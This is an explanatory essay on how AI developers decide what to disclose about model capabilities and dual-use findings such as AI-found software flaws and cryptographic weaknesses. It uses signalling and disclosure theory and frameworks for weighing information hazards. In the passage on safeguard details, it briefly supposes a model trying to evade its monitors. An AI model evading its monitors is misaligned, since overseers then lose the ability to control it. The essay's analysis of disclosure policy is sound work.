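# Disclosing AI capabilities and dual-use findings in published research

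## What AI developers disclose, and why it is difficult

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish papers, safety reports, and announcements about what new models can do and what the companies' staff have discovered with them. Governments use this material to judge whether a model endangers the public, scientists build on it, and customers and investors use it to decide where to spend their money. Some of it would also help a criminal or a hostile state, so a developer has to decide how much to say, to whom, and when.

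Deciding what to disclose is hardest when outsiders cannot use the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers largely on its own. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that a small set of cybersecurity partners received the model and that Anthropic did not plan to sell it generally. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account. The best evidence for that account was the flaws themselves, but more than 99% of them were still unrepaired on the day of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, and Anthropic described only a fraction. Publishing the full list would have convinced doubters but also shown attackers which flaws to exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the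 same difficulty in December 2026, when they announced that tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but did not publish their methods.

A capability claim is a developer's statement about what an AI system can do, whether or not it comes with evidence. Anthropic made one when it estimated that Mythos Preview had increased its own staff's productivity by an average factor of four. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure, but readers without access to the model cannot test it.

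A dual-use finding is a result that helps both legitimate users and people who want to do harm. Software flaws are the clearest example, because the engineer who repairs a flaw and the intruder who exploits it need much the same information.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A developer that exaggerates a threat may also do harm, but the definition does not cover false claims. Bostrom catalogued these risks without assessing how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

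An unreleased model is one that a developer uses or tests internally but outsiders cannot try. Charnock and colleagues distinguish this from an internally deployed model, which does sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data for its successors. A developer may also sell an internally deployed model. The term "unreleased" is imprecise, because Charnock and colleagues apply it to models available "near-exclusively" to the developer, including Mythos Preview as it stood in April.

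### Capability, method and finding

A publication can reveal what a system can do, how its developer built it, or what someone discovered by using it. These three kinds of information endanger different people and call for different precautions, though people tend to group them together as "dangerous information".

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra, a model it had not released, might have "critical" hacking abilities. The rating comes from the company's own scale for AI risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). A hostile reader learns from it that such a model is possible and that OpenAI may have one, but not how to carry out an attack. Bostrom would class this as an idea hazard, because showing that something can be done, as with the nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try it. He also describes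 an attention hazard, in which a warning steers an adversary towards the most promising of many ways to do harm. Both risks are real, but they are slow and indirect, and a capability claim can give defenders time. For that reason, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, argued in 2025 that the public should hear of new capabilities sooner after developers notice them.

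Information about how a developer built a system mostly helps its competitors. For example, Charnock and colleagues argue that if a company reported what share of its computing power went to internal models, rivals could infer its research strategy, and a sudden shift towards internal use might push them to speed up their own work. Disclosing which family a model belongs to could reveal a new training run long before release. Details of a model's safeguards pose a security risk as well as a commercial one, since a thief, or a model trying to evade its monitors, could use them. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to auditors and regulators. OpenAI published this kind of summary when it said that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The public learns from this that AI is helping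 to build AI, but a rival would gain little. The argument is based on reasoning and what companies already publish, not on measured losses, so the size of the commercial risk remains a matter of judgement.

Of the things AI developers disclose, findings carry the most acute risk, though often also the shortest-lived. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, against V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Next Web reports that the model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have chained together to escape the sealed area where V8 runs code. OpenAI told Google privately, and Google shipped a fix. The danger to Chrome's users shrank as the fix reached them, and the pair of flaws now has a public identifier. Security researchers call this process coordinated disclosure. Those who can fix a flaw are told first, and the public is told after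 an agreed period. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws privately by default and usually waits for the software maker's consent before going public.

Other findings cannot be fixed with a patch. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. Because of the attack, HAWK would need keys twice as large for the same security, which removed much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the American standards competition the day after the announcement. No production system was at risk, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) points out, so the company could describe the attack openly. Whether to disclose a comparable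 attack on a scheme already in wide use would have been a much harder decision.

Disclosing one kind of information can reveal another. A finding is evidence of capability. In the week before its warning about Astra, OpenAI published the model's proofs of ten long-standing mathematical problems and put the cost of each at about $2,000, so readers learned a lot about a system they could not use. An account of a finding can also reveal the method. Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview had reached the HAWK attack semi-autonomously, inside a software framework that let it act as an agent, after an extensive literature review and with occasional nontechnical direction from people. That explanation is far from a full set of instructions, but a well-equipped imitator would learn from it how little human help was necessary.

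### Forms and audiences

Developers can publish in several ways, each of which suits some kinds of evidence better than others. A research paper gives specialists enough detail to challenge its argument. AI companies often post papers before peer review. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a report that its Claude agents had searched a large database and found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria.

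A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities and risks. Publishing the card at release is only a custom, so it can come late or not at all. Transformer complained in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before any safety results and that OpenAI had issued no card for GPT-4.1. Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview without a general release, though the custom did not require it. Charnock and colleagues would prefer a separate report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the models' use changes significantly, because a card written for one product can miss research work that contributes to no particular product.

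Blog posts and social media posts are faster to publish than papers, and the company chooses what goes into them. They usually give the main claim, sometimes without a paper to support it. Released proofs and code let readers verify the most, because a specialist can check the proof or run the program. A developer can also release the model itself, as OpenAI did in stages with GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019.

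AI developers also share some information privately. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's staff could read the models' raw written reasoning and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR then wrote both private reports and the public one.

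Only the private briefing lets a developer choose its readers. Anything else reaches every audience at once, and they want different things from it.

Researchers want to check a result, build on it, and know who had it first. Days after Anthropic announced its DNA finding, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, claimed that his own unpublished research described the same viral signatures. He had used Claude extensively in that research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. A dispute like this depends on how the discovery was made, and a developer has commercial reasons to say little about that.

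Rivals read developers' disclosures for hints, and they can also learn from the models directly. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other American agencies warned that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, which gives a developer one more reason not to release its best system.

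Customers look for numbers they can compare, but those numbers may not measure what customers think they do. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of requests in categories such as building exploits and bypassing authentication, while OpenAI's standard model, with its usual safeguards, completes 1.5%. The Next Web notes that the underlying model is the same, so the gap reflects how often requests are refused and is not evidence of greater skill. Investors act before anyone has checked the claims. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the DNA announcement, and The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026) reported that Bitcoin fell by almost a tenth over 24 hours in December, although no technical details were public.

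Governments increasingly get access to models before the public does. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The White House has also asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework that it does not plan to publish in detail. Safety advocates object to the secrecy. A Semafor columnist defends some of it in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, arguing that early knowledge of offensive cyber abilities is strategically valuable to the government. This is a fair description of the government's interest, and it means officials may want a finding both fixed and kept secret.

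Withholding a finding does not fully protect it from attackers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raised the possibility of thieves stealing code-breaking methods from the AI companies that discovered them. Bostrom writes that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide a secret may infer that it is worth having. A developer that announces a finding but withholds the details knowingly takes this risk.

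### Why the problem has grown

Developers have always had a newer model in the laboratory than the one on sale. The time between internal use and release has not lengthened steadily. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023, while outside testers had about three weeks with GPT-5. Anthropic used Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. But companies can now do more with a model in that time, and a general release may not follow. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too.

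Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer on this point in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought AI companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth thought companies would release them. One participant suggested that companies would hold back the full model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. Others named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Twenty opinions are weak evidence of what companies will do, but by April much the same had happened with Mythos Preview, whose developer boasted about the model while restricting access to it.

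Meanwhile, unreleased models have begun to produce results that matter outside the companies. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model running as thousands of agents for about 88 hours. In security, models have found the flaws and cryptographic weaknesses already described. The DNA finding also took little time. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 sequences of one type of enzyme.

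The difficulty differs by field. A mathematician can usually publish a whole proof without endangering anyone, and readers can check it without access to the model. The details that would convince a reader that a software flaw is real are also the dangerous ones. Biology has a further obstacle, because even full publication may leave the main question open until someone does the laboratory work. Anthropic's scientists confirmed by experiment that the DNA repeats produce short pieces of RNA, but they do not yet know what the system does in nature. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved in the work, told reporters that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

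## What makes a published capability claim believable

A company with a weak model can publish the same announcement as a company with a strong one, and readers who cannot try the model can rarely tell the two apart from the wording. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants, salespeople and armies, and much of what they found applies to AI developers.

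### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making and that the listener cannot check. It can still be informative if the two want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose report leads a receiver to make a decision that affects them both. The sender reports only the range in which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more the closer their interests are. At the extremes, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, and a sender whose gain is always the receiver's loss can convey nothing useful.

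A constructed example shows how much information can be lost. Suppose a developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and outsiders form their best estimate of it from the developer's announcement. The developer wants that estimate to be 10 points too high, but no higher, because customers would be disappointed. It can then make only one distinction that outsiders will believe, between "below 30" and "above 30". A developer at exactly 30 wants outsiders to estimate 40. They would estimate 15 after the first message and 65 after the second, and both are 25 points from 40, so this developer has no reason to prefer either message. With a finer set of messages, some developers would be tempted to overstate. If developers wanted outsiders to overrate them by 25 points or more, outsiders wouldn't believe even the two-way distinction.

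Many AI announcements carry little information because the company wants to seem as capable as possible, whatever the truth. It will always pick the most flattering message, so readers who know this learn nothing from it. The same company can be believable to an audience that shares its goals. OpenAI and Google both wanted the flaws in Chrome's V8 engine fixed, so Google had good reason to take OpenAI's private warning seriously before checking it. An investor who hears that OpenAI's models are good at finding flaws has less reason to take the company's word.

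### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can be more persuasive than a verbal claim. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but if studying is harder for less productive people, a degree can distinguish them from more productive applicants, even if the course teaches nothing useful for the job. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Spence's later description of such a signal as an activity whose cost "varies with product quality".

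An expensive demonstration is persuasive only if it would cost a weaker developer more than being believed is worth. Suppose being believed is worth $50 million. A demonstration that costs a capable developer $5 million and would cost a weaker one $200 million is persuasive, because only the capable developer would pay for it. If it would cost either of them $40 million, both would pay, and readers would learn nothing. Signalling can also be wasteful. The MIT economist David Autor points out in lecture notes on Spence's paper that people may pay for signals that benefit them privately but are worth less to society than they cost. A spectacular but useless AI demonstration would be an example.

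An AI capability claim is more believable when a weaker developer would find it hard to publish the same thing. A weaker developer could easily publish a blog post or a long system card, since it can write as many pages as a strong one. The card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. But Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of eight release documents from four companies, warns that the evidence that matters most for decisions can stay inside the company. Test scores are somewhat harder to match, although a weaker company can choose the tests on which its model does well.

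A capability claim is much harder to fake when it rests on a correct proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. A company with a weak model would have to find people who could solve the problem and then persuade them to give up the credit. Even so, the proof shows only that someone solved the problem, not that an AI did. When OpenAI published Astra's ten proofs, specialists could check the mathematics, but they had to take OpenAI's word for the figure of about $2,000 per proof.

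Declining to release a model fails the test because the companies whose claims are false lose the least by doing it. A company with a strong model gives up revenue by keeping it off the market, while a company without one gives up nothing by announcing that it will not sell one.

Costs can also differ in timing and in whether the sender can avoid them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI using four categories Quek developed for international relations. The last column below extends these categories to capability claims and is only illustrative.

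| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example from AI | Possible use in a capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A promise to publish the evidence by a set date |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does next | A large investment in testing facilities | An expensive public demonstration |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Sustained verification of AI systems | Repeated access for outside testers |
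| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the money | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | A deposit that the developer gets back if testers reproduce the result |

The CSET brief is about intentions, such as whether a government means to keep a promise about autonomous weapons. One of its cases is Anthropic's early decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a comparable chatbot. The brief treats the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. This is consistent with the point about unreleased models, because Anthropic was trying to show restraint, and the later release of Claude confirmed that there had been a product to hold back.

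Capability is in one respect easier to demonstrate than intention. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a government's aims may change after it offers that reassurance. A capability claim avoids this difficulty because it describes what a model can do at the time of the announcement, such as find a given flaw.

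Another difficulty that Patell and Guest raise does apply to AI companies. They argue that sunk costs would not reassure anybody, because an aggressive state gains even more from looking peaceful than a peaceful one does, and would spend as much to look that way. A struggling AI company may likewise gain more from a reputation for brilliance than the market leader would, and it will pay for the same demonstration if it can raise the money. Large spending on computers is evidence of wealth and perhaps of confidence, but only weak evidence of what the resulting model can do.

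Reducible costs look better in theory, because only an honest sender gets its money back. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The theory behind the experiments concerns threats and promises between states, so the result is at most weak evidence about companies. Still, it gives some reason to try deposits and similar arrangements, which AI developers could afford far more easily than large sunk costs.

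### Why silence usually counts against a developer

A company can withhold a proof or a working attack but cannot show one it does not have, which makes this kind of evidence hard to fake. Economists distinguish it from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two as opposite ends of a range. Most AI announcements fall in between, since lying outright risks lawsuits and leaks.

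Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied claims that can be verified. A salesman in his model knows several facts about a product and may report or conceal each of them, but may not misreport any. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman conceals is bad, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

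In a constructed example, developers' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Outsiders can verify any claim a developer publishes, and they assume a developer that publishes nothing has the average capability of all those that publish nothing.

Suppose that at first only developers above 90 publish. The silent ones range from 0 to 90, so outsiders value each of them at 45. Every silent developer above 45 would then do better by publishing. Once they have all done so, the silent ones range from 0 to 45 and outsiders value them at 22.5, which gives everyone above 22.5 a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues because the best silent developer is always better than the average silent one. In the end every developer discloses, except perhaps one at exactly 0, which has nothing to gain or lose.

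The argument depends on outsiders noticing when something is missing. In Milgrom's basic model, the buyer can even verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything, an assumption Milgrom admits is extreme. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Similarly, if a company publishes results on 10 tests from a familiar set of 40, a reader should suspect that the other 30 results would be no more impressive than the weakest of the 10.

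### Where unravelling stops

In practice, companies withhold a lot of information. Kevin Smith works through two well-known explanations from accounting research in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 explanation is that disclosure is costly, because a company may have to pay for verification or its evidence may help competitors. In the constructed example, suppose publishing reduces a developer's payoff by 10 points. A developer at the borderline capability t gets t − 10 if it publishes and t/2, the average of everyone below it, if it does not. These are equal at t = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, outsiders value them at 10, and everyone else publishes. Silence is still bad news, but it shows only that a developer's capability is below 20. If publishing reduced the payoff by 50 points or more, nobody would publish.

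Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Competitors gain nothing from such information, so fear of helping them is not a good explanation. In the model, some managers have no news and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

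Suppose one developer in five has not tested its model and so has nothing to publish, however good the model is. The untested models average 50, which raises outsiders' estimate of silent developers. Developers that have tested and scored below about 31 now stay silent too, and outsiders value every silent developer at about 31. As the share of developers with nothing to report grows, more low-scoring developers can stay silent without being identified.

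Dye's explanation fits unreleased models well. Outsiders often do not know whether a company has a new model, let alone whether anyone has tested it for a given skill. A fixed reporting schedule, such as the report every 90 days that Charnock and colleagues recommend, would help. If outsiders know that a test took place in March, they can infer something from a missing result in April.

### When the best evidence is dangerous

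Neither explanation covers a developer whose results are too good to publish. Change the constructed example so that disclosure is free up to a capability of 80 but too dangerous above it. Developers above 80 now have to be silent. They number 20 out of every 100 and average 90, so they add 1,800 points to the total capability of the silent group. Developers below some level t choose to be silent and add t × t/2, or t²/2. The borderline developer is one whose own capability equals the value that outsiders place on silence:

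t = (t²/2 + 1800) / (t + 20)

This simplifies to t² + 40t − 3600 = 0, so t is about 43. Only developers between 43 and 80 publish. Nearly two-thirds of all developers don't publish, and outsiders value each of them at 43. A developer at 5 gains a lot from this, while one at 95 loses more than half of its value.

The weakest and the strongest developers then both stay silent. The weak do not have to lie about having dangerous results, because outsiders know that some silent companies have a good reason. This holds even if the dangerous group is small. If only developers above 95 had to keep quiet, those below about 27 would still stay silent too. Smith describes a similar result by Alfred Wagenhofer, who in 1990 studied firms whose best news might provoke someone to take action against them. In some versions of the model, firms disclosed only moderately good news.

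Sceptics already read AI announcements this way. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argued on the same day that the real constraint was a hardware shortage and that safety was a convenient way to present it. One commentator's opinion does not establish that, but the restriction alone was compatible with either explanation.

The example simplifies by putting capability on a single scale and assuming that everyone agrees where the danger begins. In practice the company usually makes that judgement itself, so a weaker company can more easily claim that its results are too dangerous to publish. The example also leaves out any way of showing strength other than full publication, though a developer at 95 would value one highly. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the same point about governments, which must decide whether, how and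 through which channels to reveal a capability.

### What silence told Georgy Flyorov

When researchers don't publish, their silence can reveal that they have an important secret or that their results are weak. In 1940, American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his 1940 discovery, made with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. He had expected other physicists to take this up, but he found no response. He also noticed that the leading Western researchers on fission had stopped publishing about it altogether.

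Flyorov concluded, correctly and without seeing any secret documents, that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence already had reports of British work on the bomb, so historians cannot say how much difference the letter made.

In Milgrom's model, a buyer would have assumed that the physicists stopped publishing because they had found nothing. Flyorov concluded that they had found something, because he knew how able they were, how much they had published until recently, and why they might want to hide a success.

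An AI developer faces the same risk if it normally publishes its results in a field and then stops, because rivals and intelligence agencies can watch for researchers who go quiet, much as Flyorov did. A company that has always published little on a subject reveals less when it withholds a finding. A developer that expects to withhold some findings therefore does better to set a policy early and apply it to dull results as well as alarming ones, although outsiders then lose the dull results too.

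### Arrow's information paradox

A developer who tries to avoid publication by dealing privately with the people who need the information faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it.

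If a company says it has found a way to break a widely used encryption scheme, a bank that relies on the scheme will want to know whether this is true before spending heavily to replace it. The company can prove its claim by explaining the attack, but then the bank's staff know the attack too. The same problem arises when nothing is being sold, because a company that publishes its method to earn the public's trust also gives the method to anyone who wants it.

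Inventors usually deal with the paradox by patenting, which lets them show an invention and still control its use. Patents do not help with dangerous findings, because the patent office publishes the details and criminals will use them without a licence. Confidentiality agreements work better among parties that can sue each other, although the seller still has to trust everyone who reads the document.

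The paradox is weaker for capabilities than for methods or findings. A customer can send questions to a model and judge the answers without receiving the model, and companies sell access to AI on this basis. Distillation makes this less secure for the company, and a customer cannot send questions to an unreleased model.

### Why developers publish

How sceptical a reader should be depends partly on what the developer hopes to gain. Strong results help a company recruit researchers, many of whom want to work where the field is moving fastest and to have their names on the work. They also attract investors, who fund capabilities long before they earn anything. Publication also establishes who made a discovery first, which was the issue in the dispute over Anthropic's DNA finding.

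Companies also want to influence policy, which can lead them to overstate or understate what their models can do. A company seeking government contracts, or controls on exports to foreign rivals, has reason to describe AI as powerful and the competition as close. If it is worried about regulation, it has reason to describe the same models as useful and manageable. A developer may also understate its progress to avoid a rule that applies only above a certain capability level, or to keep competitors from noticing a promising line of research.

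According to Smith, whether a firm discloses good news depends largely on whether the news is also good for its rivals. A firm that has found a way to cut its own costs publishes the news because it discourages rivals, but a firm that has found growing demand for a product its rivals also sell keeps quiet because the news would encourage them. An AI result may both discourage and encourage rivals, since it shows them that the company is ahead and that the capability is achievable.

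It is hard to draw firm conclusions from any of this because the models mostly assume a sender who has a single aim and speaks once. An AI company contains researchers who want credit, security staff who want secrecy and salespeople who want attention, and an announcement may be a compromise that none of them would have written. CSET adds that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An outsider who assumes every sentence is calculated will sometimes see intent where there was none.

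Companies also deal repeatedly with the same regulators, customers and journalists, which gives them reasons for candour that the simple models leave out. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may do it to build a reputation for being forthcoming or because they fear lawsuits. AI developers likewise publish tests that show their models behaving badly, but their motive is harder to judge because a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power.

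Outsiders can strengthen these incentives. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage examines how developers can show that their systems are not a danger to others, and he faces the same conflict between proof and secrecy. He suggests that companies or states share information in small steps, each waiting for the other to reciprocate before going further. He also suggests that governments require certain disclosures, so that no company is disadvantaged by going first. Finally, he proposes rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, like those American regulators pay in cases of financial fraud. Such rewards would make false claims riskier without requiring honest companies to reveal anything.

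Reputation does less to keep claims honest when the stakes are highest. Patell and Guest note that states hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, and that a state with an overwhelming advantage might no longer care about its reputation. A company close to bankruptcy, or one that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, may not care much either.

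## Judging whether a finding is too dangerous to publish

A developer with a dual-use finding has to estimate how much harm publication would add, which differs between parts of the finding. Bostrom calls the danger of specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, a data hazard. A developer can avoid a data hazard by leaving the details out, but publication may still create an idea hazard by revealing that something can be done, or an attention hazard by drawing attention to information that is already public.

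The December announcement about cryptography gave attackers little to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. But a hostile state with its own strong models may benefit from knowing that such weaknesses exist and that AI can help find them. The companies accepted this idea hazard to get people to replace the vulnerable encryption sooner.

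Saying nothing would not have stopped people from discussing the subject. In late November, rumours spread that an AI company could break RSA, a widely used encryption method. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson repeated one version on his blog and later struck it out, and Elon Musk said he had heard another from "a few people". The AI companies did not comment, and some readers mistook a theoretical Anthropic paper unrelated to RSA for the rumoured attack. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. He cites Peter Wright's rather dull memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

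### Five questions to ask about the details

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when published research helps attackers more than defenders. They considered only security, not the other benefits of science. Their analysis comes down to five questions.

1. Who could use the details? Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific insight mostly helps experts. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

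2. What would those people still lack? A working attack program may be all they need. Other findings are useless without money, equipment and practical skill.

3. How soon would they get the details anyway? Attackers may make the discovery themselves or learn it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since a finding that a state would soon make may be beyond most criminals.

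4. Can defenders act on the finding? They gain little if they already know about the weakness or if no good defence exists.

5. How long would a fix take to reach everyone? The owner of a website can repair it centrally, but a change to door locks has to be made one building at a time.

Researchers need to compare how long attackers would take to rediscover a flaw with how long a fix would take. In a hypothetical example, attackers will find a flaw on their own in 12 months, and defenders start work on a fix when they hear of the flaw or when attackers first use it. The table shows for how many months attackers know of the flaw while some users still lack the fix.

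| What the developer does | If a fix takes 1 month | If a fix takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything at once | 1 | 36 |
| Tells nobody | 1 | 36 |
| Tells defenders to start but keeps the method from attackers | 0 | 24 |

Telling nobody is no safer than publishing everything, because defenders lose the year they could have spent working on a fix before attackers find the flaw. If the fix is slow, the developer will probably have to warn so many people that attackers hear about the flaw too, which may speed up their search. If the warning halves their search time to six months, users are exposed for 30 months, which is still better than the 36 months under silence or full publication. If attackers can find the flaw within days of the warning, warning defenders has almost no advantage. The developer therefore needs to judge how much knowing that the flaw exists would help a competent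 attacker, as well as how much the method would.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, sets out a procedure for judging such risks in biology. A project's leader rates the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a grid converts the two ratings into one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Some risky projects may continue but have to leave methods or data out of their publications, and in rare cases the organisation stops the work. Project leaders answer the first questions before they submit a proposal, answer more within eight weeks of starting, and repeat the whole assessment at the end. An independent body reviews the answers. The ratings are still guesses, but project leaders have to write them down early, when a project is easier to change and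 there is no paper to give up yet.

### Do the lessons of software security apply?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument over GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages for fear people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from software security, where coordinated disclosure is the usual practice. They said that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding part of it back was futile.

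Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software flaws was misleading. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically, while AI misuse tends to exploit habits that people cannot easily give up. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Software that detects fakes may not help much. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that when they filtered its articles through a detector, those that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

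They reached this conclusion mainly by comparing fields, without counting how often publication had led to attacks, and they were considering models that imitate people. AI developers now also have to decide what to publish about flaws that their models find in other people's software, and the lessons of software security apply directly to those decisions.

A recent example is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the web. Attackers with a ready-made program would need little skill to exploit flaws like these, and others were likely to find them soon. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that the security firm Calif found them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that another firm, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's developers could act on the information, and they issued emergency patches on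 21 October 2026. All five answers favour telling the developers privately and publishing a warning with the patch. But each site's operator still had to install the patches, and some took their sites offline as attempts to exploit the flaws surged. Attackers can learn much about a flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code, and a researcher who publishes a working attack on the same day makes their job easier still.

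The cryptographic weaknesses are harder to deal with, because they lie in the underlying mathematics and organisations have to replace the whole method. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own switch to new methods by several years and still expect it to take until the first half of 2027. A locksmithing case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe is a better comparison than an ordinary software flaw. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. How quickly a fix can spread is therefore a better guide to a finding's danger than whether it came from AI research or software security.

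### A viral design method and a training technique

Suppose a developer builds a model that designs harmless viruses to carry gene therapies into particular tissues, and finds that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A trained virologist with a laboratory could make more use of the method than an amateur, but would still have to produce and test the designs. RAND's paper describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western books and journals. These publications helped the group to set up a basic laboratory and begin growing bacteria, but were not enough for it to carry out the large-scale attack it had planned.

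Someone trying to reproduce the model may also lack data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of part of a US National Academies report, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. A carefully prepared dataset could therefore save an attacker more work than a description of the method. Defenders might have no countermeasure, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. The developer in this example should publish the medical results and hold back the trained model and the most sensitive data, unless it has good reason to think that a treatment would follow quickly.

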